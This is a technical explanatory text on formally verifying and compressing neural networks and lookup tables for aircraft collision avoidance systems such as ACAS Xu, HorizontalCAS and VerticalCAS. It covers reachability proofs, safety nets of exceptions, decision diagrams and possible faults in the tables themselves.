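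The sample covered 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 networks. In the median network, 99.66% of the volume passed. The share was above 95% in 41 networks, above 80% in another three, and 67% in the last. Every network gave an advisory that differed from the table's for some inputs inside a box.

This check finds errors between grid points, which a comparison at the grid points misses. But it does not show whether a small region of wrong advice is dangerous. An aircraft might cross the region in a second and then receive the right advisory, or the wrong advice might lead it into another such region.

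### Correct advice each second can still end in a collision

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 200 ft per second, starting 12,000 ft apart at the same altitude. The ownship's network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead. The network satisfies this requirement in every state by alternating each second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn.

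The ownship's heading swings between 0 and 3 degrees. After 30 seconds the ownship has drifted only about 160 ft to the side, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision. If the network had kept advising strong left, the aircraft would have stayed more than 4,000 ft apart.

A stricter property could forbid reversals, but some encounters require a reversal because the intruder turns. Any list of properties about single advisories has the same weakness, because an advisory's safety depends on the ones that follow it. A proof of safety therefore has to include a model of how the aircraft move.

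### Following every possible encounter forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used forward reachability, which tracks every state that an encounter could reach. Bak and Tran's search ran in the opposite direction, from collisions back to starting positions. The forward method has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into small cells.
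2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere inside it.
3. Mark all cells where an encounter can begin, such as those at the edge of the sensor's range.
4. For each marked cell and each of its possible advisories, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
5. Repeat until a near mid-air collision cell is marked or the set of marked cells stops changing.

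If the set stops changing and includes no collision, the aircraft stay safe indefinitely, because each further second would produce the same set.

One step for VerticalCAS shows how the regions grow. Take a cell in which the intruder flies level, 100 to 120 ft above the ownship, and the ownship climbs at 0 to 5 ft per second. Suppose the verification tool finds that the network could advise either a descent or a climb there. With an acceleration of 12.2 ft/s² in the advised direction, the state one second later lies in one of these ranges:

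| Advisory | Height of the intruder above the ownship | Ownship's vertical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | 101.1 to 126.1 ft | −12.2 to −7.2 ft/s |
| Climb | 88.9 to 113.9 ft | 12.2 to 17.2 ft/s |

An initial uncertainty of 20 ft has grown to 37 ft. The method then marks every cell that overlaps either range, which enlarges the set further. It also assumes that the network could give either advisory at any point in the cell, although the network gives only one at each point. The marked set therefore includes states that no real encounter could reach.

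The enlarged set can only err by including too much, so if it contains no collision, the network is safe under the assumed movements. If it does contain one, the network might still be safe, and the researchers can try again with smaller cells. Julian and Kochenderfer also tightened the ranges by using a combination of height and vertical rate in which the unknown acceleration cancels out.

### VerticalCAS: safe if the intruder flies level

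Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine small VerticalCAS networks, which gave the same advisory as the table in 94.9% of states. They divided the states into 653,600 cells, and the verification tool ReluVal took 5.5 processor-hours to find the possible advisories in each cell.

In this analysis the intruder stays level. The ownship accelerates by at most 3 ft/s² in either direction when the network advises clear of conflict, and at exactly 12.2 or 13.4 ft/s² when it has to follow an advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened each of these limits by an amount δ:

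| δ (ft/s²) | Guaranteed vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Guaranteed separation in the final set | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | | No |

The proof at δ = 5 clears the 100 ft limit by only 1 ft. The method calculates positions once a second, so this margin leaves almost no allowance for movement in between.

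With δ = 4, the proof covers the full range of accelerations that Julian and Kochenderfer assumed after a climb or descend advisory when they computed the table. Its other assumptions are narrower than theirs. They allowed the ownship to accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² when clear of conflict, compared with 7 ft/s² in the proof at δ = 4. They also allowed the intruder to accelerate at an eighth of gravity, or about 4 ft/s², while the intruder in the proof always flies level.

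The narrower assumptions are partly unavoidable. Dynamic programming weights a sudden manoeuvre by its probability, but reachability analysis requires the aircraft to avoid a collision under every possible manoeuvre, however unlikely. If an intruder could always manoeuvre as sharply as the table allows, some encounters might end in a collision whatever the network advised.

When Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the pilot might follow any advisory from the previous three seconds, many near mid-air collisions became reachable, even with exact accelerations. The network might advise a descent below an intruder while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the ownship had climbed past the intruder, the network reversed its advisory, and the cycle could start again. Adding an online cost that prevented a second reversal made all near mid-air collisions unreachable.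 The proof for delayed pilots therefore applies only to the networks combined with this rule.

### HorizontalCAS: safe if the intruder barely turns

Horizontal encounters are harder to analyse because both aircraft can turn and the state is measured from the ownship's moving position. Julian and Kochenderfer trained the HorizontalCAS networks on the intruder's *x* and *y* coordinates instead of its distance and bearing, because this gave tighter ranges. This also removes the jump in bearing directly behind the ownship. That jump probably caused one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis needed 74 million cells and 227 processor-hours.

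The ownship flies at 200 ft per second and the intruder at 185 ft per second. At δ = 0, the intruder never turns, the ownship flies straight when clear of conflict, and it turns at exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second when advised to turn. (The published turn rates swap the signs of strong left and strong right, presumably because of a printing error.) Under these assumptions, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart once they have lost vertical separation. They cannot come within 500 ft of each other between two one-second checks, because they close by at most 385 ft in that time.

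Even a slight increase in δ made a near mid-air collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table and trained new networks. They could prove these networks safe for δ = 0.2 degrees per second, but the networks alerted pilots more often. The improvement came from changing the penalty used to compute the table rather than from copying the table more closely.

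A turn of 0.2 degrees per second is still very gentle. A strong turn in ACAS Xu is 15 times as fast, and the HorizontalCAS table allows intruders to turn at up to 1 degree per second. Sheikhi and Bak's simulations suggest that the 0.2-degree-per-second limit is a serious restriction, since turning intruders caused far more collisions than those flying straight.

Two other changes also defeated the proof:

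- **Sensor error.** With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, many cells allowed both strong left and strong right. The method could not rule out endless switching between them, as in the head-on example above. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or limiting them with an online cost.
- **Equal speeds.** When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the enlarged ranges let the intruder creep closer until a collision became reachable. In general, the method cannot prove safety against an intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase it.

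The restriction on speed excludes the encounters that most need a proof. In all four collisions that Bak and Tran published, the intruder was faster than the ownship. Their rounded networks also passed at the pair of speeds used for HorizontalCAS, so a proof at that pair is weak evidence about other speeds.

Julian and Kochenderfer also asked how long the ownship could safely ignore an intruder, for instance while avoiding another aircraft. They considered starting positions from which it could fly straight for a set time and still stay 2,000 ft away from the intruder. They could prove that the networks would avoid a near mid-air collision when that time was 24 seconds, but not when it was 20. This kind of calculation shows where the advice matters for safety, so researchers could use larger cells elsewhere to save computing time.

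### Small unmanned aircraft: imperfect networks, safe encounters

Irfan and colleagues applied the same method to their networks for an early ACAS sXu prototype, the ones that sometimes disagreed with the table inside its own boxes. They fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft per second and the intruder's at 142 ft per second. A grid of 6.9 million cells was too coarse for a proof, but with 34.6 million cells they proved that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 ft apart when they lost vertical separation, assuming the intruder flew straight and the ownship turned exactly as advised.

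The networks can therefore give wrong advice in some states without causing a collision in these encounters. In the head-on example, by contrast, a network satisfied its property in every state, but the aircraft it advised still flew into the intruder.

The researchers ran the same analysis on the lookup table. They also looked separately at encounters in which both aircraft start at the same altitude and at maximum range. The table below gives the guaranteed horizontal separation in feet:

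| Extra turn rate δ (degrees per second) | Network | Score table | Network, same altitude | Score table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | | | 993 | 541 |
| 0.5 | | | 820 | 460 |

The network could be proved safe in every case where the table could, and in some where the table could not. Irfan and colleagues take this as a sign that the network does not reduce safety. However, the figures are lower limits on separation, and part of the difference may come from how much the method overestimates the reachable set in each case. Aircraft following the table might never come as close as its guaranteed limit of 410 ft. The results therefore do not show that the network is safer, only that it is easier to prove safe, which is useful for certification.

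The table also has six ownship speeds and 12 intruder speeds. The proof covers one of the 72 speed pairs, again with a slower intruder. The table's intruder speeds go up to 1,200 ft per second, more than eight times the intruder speed used in the proof.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

Reachability gives the same answer for a collision that happens once in a billion encounters as for one that happens every time. A more informative proof would put an upper limit on the collision probability. It can use the same cells and the same sets of possible advisories, but it also needs the probability of each movement. If *A*(*c*) is the set of advisories that the verification tool cannot rule out in cell *c*, the limit with *k* decisions left is

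$$P_k(c) = \max_{s \in c}\ \max_{a \in A(c)} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid s,a)\,P_{k-1}(c')$$

The calculation resembles the Bellman equation that produced the table, except that it assumes the worst of the possible advisories instead of choosing the best, and also assumes the worst state within the cell.

In the toy encounter, with two decisions left on a collision course, waiting leads to a near mid-air collision 6% of the time and turning at once does so 2.8% of the time. If the tool cannot determine whether the network will advise waiting or turning, the upper limit on the collision probability is 6%. If smaller cells show that the network always advises turning, the limit falls to 2.8%. In both cases, ordinary reachability analysis would show only that a collision is possible.

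A limit of this kind can account for an intruder that occasionally turns sharply, whereas a yes-or-no proof must either assume that such turns never happen or show that the system is safe despite them. The limit depends on the assumed probabilities, just as a simulation's result depends on its encounter model, but it has no sampling error. It also accounts for any rare fault in the network whose inputs lie within the cells it covers.

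### What each proof assumes

Every closed-loop proof in the table below assumes a single intruder flying at constant speed. The forward proofs also assume that the countdown to loss of vertical or horizontal separation is exact. An intruder that unexpectedly levels off in a HorizontalCAS encounter, for example, would break this assumption.

| System | Speeds | Intruder's behaviour | Sensor error | Response delay | What was proved |
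|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ACAS Xu networks (*Reluplex*) | Set by each property | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled | Open-loop properties only |
| VerticalCAS (Julian and Kochenderfer) | Ownship's vertical rate up to 2,500 ft per minute | Level flight | None | None | No collision for δ up to 5 ft/s² |
| VerticalCAS with a limit on reversals (Julian and Kochenderfer) | As above | Level flight | None | Up to 3 seconds | No collision with exact accelerations |
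| HorizontalCAS (Julian and Kochenderfer) | Ownship 200 ft/s, intruder 185 ft/s | Straight | None | None | At least 1,046 ft apart |
| HorizontalCAS with more frequent alerts (Julian and Kochenderfer) | As above | Turns at up to 0.2°/s | None | None | No collision |
| ACAS sXu prototype (Irfan and colleagues) | Ownship 186 ft/s, intruder 142 ft/s | Turns at up to 0.1°/s, or 0.5°/s if it starts at the same altitude | None | None | At least 819 ft apart |
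| Public ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs (Bak and Tran) | Ownship 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | Straight | None | None | No collision at one-second checks |

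## Can a compressed version be made to match the table exactly?

The sXu networks sometimes disagreed with their table, even though the aircraft in the proof stayed apart. Engineers can remove such disagreements by keeping the network and storing a list of its mistakes, or by using a kind of compression that makes none. Both methods give the aircraft the table's own advisory in every state they cover, but neither exactly preserves the scores behind the advisories, which the running system also needs.

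### A list of exceptions

A safety net is a small table of exceptions that the software consults before it runs the network. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers train a network to copy the table.
2. They compare the network with the table across the whole input space.
3. They store the table's answer wherever the network gives a different one, or wherever they cannot prove that the two agree.
4. In flight, the software looks for the current state among the exceptions. If it finds the state there, it uses the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the network.

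Even a poor network gives the right advice under this scheme, because extra mistakes only make the list longer.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a safety net for ACAS Xu. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners were neighbouring grid points, and used verification tools to find every advisory the network could give inside each box. DeepPoly, a fast tool that overestimates the range of a network's outputs, cleared about 78% of the boxes in a quarter of an hour. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours to check the rest. Any box that still failed went into the safety net.

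To keep the work manageable, the researchers fixed the ownship's speed at 438 ft per second, the intruder's at 414 ft per second, and τ at zero. That left 304,000 boxes, defined by distance, bearing and heading.

| Shape of the 45 networks | Agreement at grid points | Failed boxes | Published size of networks | Size at four bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public networks | 93.22% | 24,057 (7.9%) | 102.6 MB | 2.28 MB |
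| One more layer of 50 units | 95.42% | 6,912 (2.3%) | 122.4 MB | 2.72 MB |
| Layers that narrow from 128 units to 16 | 95.81% | 1,664 (0.5%) | 217.8 MB | 4.84 MB |

### How much memory does it need?

Later papers give different sizes for this design. Christensen and colleagues quote 122 to 218 MB from the original paper, but those figures are almost certainly wrong. The networks in the second row have 713,475 parameters in total, which take up 2.72 MB. The published 122.4 MB is exactly 45 times that, and the other two sizes are too large by the same factor. There are 45 networks, so someone apparently multiplied by the number of networks twice. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the original paper, later gave the reduction as 4 GB to 3 MB in slides. *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from the software company MathWorks, also gives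 about 3 MB for 45 networks.

Boniol and colleagues give a third figure, at least 65 MB for each table. It comes from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Arthur Clavière, another co-author, and applies when one table variable is fixed, so it does not describe the 2021 design.

With the network sizes corrected, the exceptions matter more than the original paper suggests. They take only 39 to 564 kB for its single pair of speeds, but covering all speeds at τ = 0 requires 121 times as many boxes, or 36.784 million. (The paper prints this as 36,784 million, but 12 grid values for each speed give 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of intervals, each with 304,000 boxes.) If those boxes failed at the same rate and each exception took 40 bytes, the networks in the second row would need about 33 MB of exceptions and the narrowing ones about 8 MB. Other values of τ would add to this.

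Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying that these speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft get similar advice. That may be a reasonable engineering judgement, but it does not prove an exact match at other speeds, and the table also covers aircraft more than twice as fast.

### Every grid point in two open-source systems

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS by running the networks at every grid point and storing each mistake. They first compared 120 designs, training each one five times for every network. The designs combined four depths, from two to seven hidden layers, and five widths, from 25 to 200 units, with different training targets and different rules for turning a unit's sum into its output. The ReLU rule did better than LeakyReLU and GELU, two newer rules that often do better on other tasks.

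The final systems used the best of the five training runs for each network:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list, one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

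The VerticalCAS result is surprising because VerticalCAS had far fewer mistakes than HorizontalCAS in the comparison of designs. That comparison used medians, whereas the final figure is an average, so one or two bad networks among the nine could explain the difference.

The researchers report a storage reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and more than one for VerticalCAS. Both figures compare the safety net with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, not with the much smaller tables that the networks copied. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, with a plain list of advisories in a fixed order. The list needs no coordinates, because an entry's position identifies its state. It would match the original table exactly and take up less than half the space of the HorizontalCAS safety net and less than a sixth of the space of the VerticalCAS one.

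Much of the size comes from how the software stores the exceptions. Each VerticalCAS exception takes about 280 bytes, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a 17-byte format would cut the total to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than a table storing one byte per grid point, but larger than the 17.4 MiB needed to store half a byte per point, which is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

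The experiment shows that engineers can find every exception and that the software can check the list quickly. On a desktop processor, one decision took 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS, and the limit is one second. The experiment does not show that a safety net saves memory. Christensen and colleagues call their work a demonstration of the method and warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger. They estimate that each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each part of HorizontalCAS.

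### What happens between the grid points?

Checking every grid point and checking the regions between them are different tests, and a network can pass either one while failing the other. Suppose that distance is the only input:

| Table | Network | Check at grid points | Check of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at 4,000 and 5,000 ft | Turn at both, but clear of conflict from 4,400 to 4,600 ft | Pass | Fail |
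| Clear of conflict at 6,000 and 8,000 ft, turn at 7,000 ft | Clear of conflict throughout | Fail | Pass |

In the upper row, the mistake lies between two grid points, so checking only the grid points misses it. The lower row fails at 7,000 ft but passes the check used by Damour and colleagues. Their check accepts a box if every advisory the network can give inside it is also the table's advisory at one of the box's corners. Both boxes next to 7,000 ft have a corner where the table advises clear of conflict, so the check allows the network to give that advisory anywhere in them, including at 7,000 ft.

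Damour and colleagues say that their system's outputs exactly match the table's, but their check allows small differences wherever the advice changes. In 87% of their boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, and the check accepts only that advisory. In the other 13%, it accepts any of the corners' advisories. This leeway helps explain how a network could disagree with the table at nearly 5% of grid points but fail in only 2.3% of boxes.

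Christensen and colleagues avoid the gaps by rounding every state to the nearest grid point before consulting the exceptions or the network. The network then receives only inputs that the researchers have checked. But rounding removes the network's smooth transitions between grid points.

Whether rounding reproduces the original system depends on how that system handles states between grid points, and the sources conflict on this. Julian et al. and Boniol et al. describe looking up the nearest point. Christensen et al. say the original implementations interpolate, averaging the scores of the surrounding points. MathWorks also describes interpolation and warns that the wrong scheme can cause collisions.

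Interpolation can produce advice that neither neighbouring grid point gives. Suppose weak left scores −1 at one point and −9 at the next, weak right scores −9 and −1, and clear of conflict scores −2 at both. Halfway between the points, both turns average −5, so clear of conflict scores best. A system that rounds would advise a turn there. A network that copied the interpolated scores perfectly would fail the box check, because the table advises a turn at both points.

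### Compression without approximation

A binary decision diagram represents a rule as a sequence of yes-or-no tests and stores repeated parts only once. Suppose a system advises a turn if the intruder is near and is also either ahead or closing. A full decision tree tests all three conditions on every path, which takes seven tests and leads to eight outcomes. Two simplifications turn the tree into a diagram: remove any test whose answers lead to the same place, and merge any identical branches. Three tests remain:

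1. Is the intruder near? If not, advise clear of conflict. If so, go to test 2.
2. Is it ahead? If so, advise a turn. If not, go to test 3.
3. Is it closing? If so, advise a turn. If not, advise clear of conflict.

All eight combinations still lead to the right advice. The size of the diagram depends on the order of the tests. If it tests "ahead" first, then "near", then "closing", the diagram has four tests, because it needs two for "near". For an intruder ahead, the "near" test determines the advice, but for any other intruder the diagram may still have to test "closing".

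Boniol and colleagues applied this to their five ACAS Xu tables. They numbered the grid values of each variable and wrote the numbers in binary, which gave 30 yes-or-no inputs. They used Gray code, a form of binary in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. Counting from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100 in ordinary binary but 010 to 110 in Gray code. Because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, this coding lets them share more of the diagram.

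The researchers' software also searched for a good order for the tests. For the table used after a strong right turn, this reduced the diagram from 902,180 tests to 483,638. They stored the states for four of the five advisories, and the fifth applies when none of the others does.

Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the whole set to about 12 MB. Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into ordinary C code and compared its output with every entry in the tables, and all the advisories matched. Because the diagrams are exact, the researchers could also use them to test safety properties on the tables' own logic.

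Part of the reduction comes from storing only the advisory for each state instead of five scores. The scores take about ten bytes per state in the original table, whereas three bits are enough to identify one of five advisories. A plain list of advisories would take about 34 MB per table, 28 times smaller than the original. The diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than that list.

The diagrams are also fast. On the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, the diagram took 7.4 microseconds on average and a neural network took 514. The original table did not fit in the board's memory. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took more than 2.2 microseconds but used over 70% of the on-chip memory. The timing tests used only one of the five diagrams, so the complete set would need a larger chip or external memory.

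### An exact advisory is not an exact system

The diagrams preserve the winning advisory for each state but discard the scores. Suppose two intruders are nearby and the table gives these invented scores, of which the highest is best:

| Advisory | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −30 | −4 | −34 |
| Weak left | −1 | −40 | −41 |
| Weak right | −2 | −5 | −7 |

For intruder 1 alone, the best advisory is weak left, and for intruder 2 alone it is clear of conflict. For both together it is weak right, whether the system adds the two scores or uses the worse one. A diagram would return only "weak left" and "clear of conflict". Turning left would lead towards intruder 2 and flying on would lead towards intruder 1, but the diagram's output would not show that a turn to the right avoids both.

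Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot directly handle several intruders. The same problem arises with one intruder, because the tracker usually supplies several possible states. If the two columns are equally likely positions of the same aircraft, the weighted scores are half the sums above, and weak right is again best. Applying online costs also requires the scores.

Adding the scores to the diagrams is possible in principle. Boniol and colleagues estimate that it would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Nearby states often share an advisory but have slightly different scores, so there would be fewer identical branches to merge. The researchers suggest making room by separately handling large regions where the advice is constant, but they have not yet built this version.

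Safety nets have a similar weakness. Damour and colleagues trained most of their networks to reproduce scores but checked only the resulting advisories. A network can rank the right advisory first in every state and get the second-best score badly wrong. If the network for intruder 1 gave weak right a score of −40 instead of −2, its advice for that intruder would stay the same. But the sum for weak right would fall to −45, and the system would advise clear of conflict.

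A limit on the score error would prevent this. If no score is off by more than *e*, a weighted average over possible states is off by at most *e*, and the best advisory cannot change as long as it leads by more than 2*e*. When the system adds the scores of *n* intruders, the lead has to exceed 2*ne*:

$$Q(a^*) - Q(a) > 2ne \quad\text{for every other advisory } a$$

An engineer could build a safety net on this basis by storing the table's scores wherever the network's error exceeds *e*. The list of exceptions would probably be longer, because it would include inaccurate scores as well as wrong advisories. The network could still choose a different advisory from the table when scores were close, but the engineer would know how close they had to be. Both teams built their safety nets from advisories instead.

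### What case remains for a neural network?

If the system needed only the best advisory for one known state, there would be little reason to use a neural network. The 120-million-state table that Julian and colleagues compressed would fit in 45 MB if stored as a plain list of advisories, well under their 120 MB target. The five newer tables would take about 168 MB, which fits in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. The diagrams are smaller still, so a network with a safety net would add a training process and a verification problem for no clear benefit.

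The best argument for a network is that it can store approximations of all five scores in a few megabytes. Julian and colleagues relied on these scores in their simulations, which included sensor noise and online costs. Networks trained only to output the best advisory, like those of Christensen and colleagues, lose this advantage. They made fewer mistakes than networks trained on scores in HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, but Damour and colleagues had found the opposite for ACAS Xu. In their widest design, a network trained on scores matched 96.33% of advisories, while one trained only on advisories matched 76.06%. This suggests that keeping the scores need not make the advisories less accurate, although Damour and colleagues tried training only on advisories in just one design.

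The scores are also data, so some other lossless method might make them small enough. The folded tables from 2016 suggest this would be hard, since the most faithful one still took 813 MB and was not quite exact. But flight computers have more memory than they used to, so a method that reached a few hundred megabytes might now be good enough.

Networks may also give better advice than the table between grid points, as Julian, Lopez and colleagues believed theirs did, though the statistical evidence is borderline. Any such improvement is a departure from the table, so a safety net that forces the nearest grid point's advisory would remove it along with the mistakes. An engineer who wants to keep it has to give up an exact match and show by other means that the remaining departures are safe.

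## How could the table itself be wrong?

A network that matches the table exactly also copies every mistake in the table. If the network and the table choose the same advisory in every state, and the rest of the system stays the same, an aircraft using the network receives the same advice at every second as one using the table, so it flies the same path. Any encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision with the table therefore ends the same way with the network.

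A network that matches its table in every state scores 100% whether the table is good or bad, so agreement with the table is no evidence about the table's quality. If engineers have other evidence that the table is safe, that evidence also applies to a perfect copy. This argument does not show that any particular table is faulty.

### Optimal under which assumptions?

Dynamic programming produces an optimal table, meaning that no other policy has a better expected score under the designers' costs, their model of how aircraft move, their grid and their assumptions about how pilots respond. If any of these is wrong, the table can give bad advice, which a neural network trained to copy it can reproduce.

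The penalties and the grid are both matters of judgement. In the toy encounter, lowering the penalty for a turn from 6 to 5 changed the best advisory. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists the grid for a development version of the airliner tables. Its distances are at most 500 ft apart up to 40,000 ft, and the next values are 100,000 and 200,000 ft. The designers chose this spacing to work well in encounters they considered realistic while keeping the tables to a modest size.

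The pilot's response matters at least as much. In the toy encounter, the aircraft starts turning as soon as the system advises it. Suppose instead that the pilot takes one time step to respond. With one decision left, a turn advisory now comes too late to have any effect. With two decisions left, advising a turn at once still helps in the second step, and the score becomes

$$-6 + 0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times (-1) = -11.5$$

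In the second step, when the aircraft is turning, the expected collision penalty is −10 for an intruder on a collision course and −1 for one that is clear.

| Assumed response | Score of waiting | Score of advising a turn now | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −9 | −9.4 | Wait |
| One step late | −26 | −11.5 | Turn |

If the designers assume that pilots respond immediately, the table advises waiting, with an expected collision risk of 6%. If pilots actually respond one step late, the risk is 26%, because the later turn advisory takes effect too late. Advising a turn at once would have reduced the risk to 5.5%. A network that copies the table perfectly has the same 26% risk. A network that departs from the table by advising a turn in this state is much safer, but would score worse in a comparison with the table.

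The airliner system's designers assume that pilots respond to a first advisory within five seconds and to a strengthened one within three. The table is optimal under that assumption, so it may not be optimal for a remote pilot who takes longer.

### The table that split its alerts

The developers of ACAS Xu had to correct a table that was optimal for its original scores. Those scores led to many split advisories, which Julian and colleagues call undesirable because the system ends the alert before the threat has passed. The developers changed the scores and added the probability of a split to the measures used in simulation. The earlier test on 1.5 million encounters had measured collisions, alerts and reversals, but not splits.

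Comparing the 2016 network with its table could not have revealed this problem. The network gave the table's advice in 98% of states, and copying an alert that ended too early counted as a success. A split also extends over several seconds, so someone has to run the system through whole encounters to count splits.

Splits are difficult to penalise directly because each state in the table includes the previous advisory but none of the earlier ones. If the system advises a turn, then clear of conflict, then another turn, the only advisory included in the state at the third step is clear of conflict, so the second alert looks the same as a first alert. The designers can penalise ending or starting an alert, but to penalise the full sequence they would have to add more history to the state, which would enlarge the table. The penalty for advising clear of conflict while the aircraft are still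 on course to pass within 4,000 ft discourages splits indirectly.

Julian and colleagues give no split rate for the old table, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Split alerts prompted the revision, but the revised table still split its alerts in about one in seven of the simulated encounters that had an alert. The final networks, which copy the table imperfectly, did so slightly less often.

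The revision also changed what counted as a correct network. A network that matched the old table perfectly would now be wrong wherever a different advisory had the best score in the new table.

### The ten properties, tested on tables

Boniol and colleagues directly tested the ten *Reluplex* properties on ACAS Xu tables. Their decision diagrams reproduce each table's advisory at every grid point, so a program can search for every state that meets a property's conditions but has the wrong advisory. If it finds none, the property holds throughout the table. They tested nine properties on all five tables, one for each previous advisory, and property 8 only on the table for a previous advisory of weak left, where it applies.

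Of these 46 tests, 36 passed and 10 failed. Properties 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 held wherever the researchers tested them. These are the other four:

| Property | Result on the early networks | Previous advisory in the tables that fail | Previous advisory in the tables that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: clear of conflict scores within a threshold for a distant, slow intruder | Proved on 41 of 45, timed out on 4 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | Weak left, weak right |
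| 2: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory in those states | Violated by 35 of 36, all for previous turns | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | Weak left, weak right |
| 5: strong right for a very close intruder from the left | Proved on 1, for previous clear of conflict | Weak right, strong right | Clear of conflict, weak left, strong left |
| 7: no strong turn with 100 seconds of vertical separation left | Timed out on 1, for previous clear of conflict | Weak left, weak right | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |

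Boniol and colleagues looked up the violating states in the original tables and found the same advisories there, so their compression did not cause the violations. They conclude that several properties proved on the networks do not hold in the tables, but this could be true only of property 1. Nobody had proved property 7 on a network, and 35 of the 36 networks tested had violated property 2. Property 5 had been proved only for a previous advisory of clear of conflict, and the table for that advisory also satisfies it.

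Even there, the two tests probably checked different things. In *Reluplex*, property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500, and property 2 requires this score not to be the worst of the five. The diagrams store no scores, so neither requirement can be checked on them as written. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they restated the two properties. The obvious replacement for both is "the system advises clear of conflict". This would make the properties identical, since they cover the same range of inputs, and their results are indeed the same in all five tables.

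If this is what the researchers did, the restated requirement is much stricter than the original property 2. A table that ranks "clear of conflict" second satisfies the original but fails the restated version. The failures would then show that the tables sometimes advise a turn when the intruder is distant and slow, but not that they violate either property as first written.

The public networks almost certainly learned from an earlier table, so differences between them and the newer table could also come from a later revision rather than a copying error. Property 8 is a clearer case because the early network violated it with advice that differed from its own table's, and the newer table satisfies it, which is consistent with a copying error.

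A pass on the tables can also be weak evidence, because the diagrams cover only grid points. Each angle has 39 grid values, which would be about 9.5 degrees apart if evenly spaced, and there are 41 distances. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 ft and bearings within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, so it may include only a few grid points. If a property included none, the program would find no violation and report a pass. The number of grid points each property covers would show how strong the evidence from its result is.

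### A faulty table, a bad property or the wrong states?

A violation can mean that the table gives bad advice, that the property requires the wrong thing, or that someone has applied a sound property to states it wasn't meant to cover. The ten failures include plausible examples of each.

Property 5 was probably applied too widely. Its formal definition covers only states where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", but the violations occur only where it was a right turn. The near mid-air collision has also already happened in these states, so no advisory can avoid its penalty. The remaining differences in score may come largely from the smaller penalties for alerting or changing advice.

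**Property 7** was also written only for a previous advisory of clear of conflict, but its violations show something odd in the stored table. With 100 seconds left, the tables sometimes advise a strong turn after a weak one, but never after a strong one. An aircraft could therefore receive a strong turn for one second and a weaker advisory the next, which seems pointless with so much time left. The running system might behave differently, because one of its online costs penalizes weakening or ending a strong turn. Engineers would have to run the complete system to find out whether a pilot would ever see this behavior.

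**Properties 1 and 2** may be too strict after a strong turn, if the tables share the early networks' bias towards repeating the previous advisory. That explanation does not cover the table used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, because the system would then be starting a new alert. The intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and flies at no more than 60 ft per second. If the ownship flies at 1,200 ft per second, the aircraft need at least 44 seconds to come within 500 ft of each other. Even a weak turn would take the ownship 4,000 ft off its original path in about 16 seconds, so the system could wait. If the restated property is the one suggested above, this alert looks unnecessary and is the best candidate among the ten for a fault in the table.

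A designer might still defend a table that violates the property, because an early, gentle turn may have a better expected score than waiting and risking a more disruptive turn later. To settle the question, engineers would look at the scores in the violating states, simulate the encounters with and without the early alert, and decide whether the scoring reflects what operators want. They could not rely on the property alone, because it too is only someone's statement of what the system should do.

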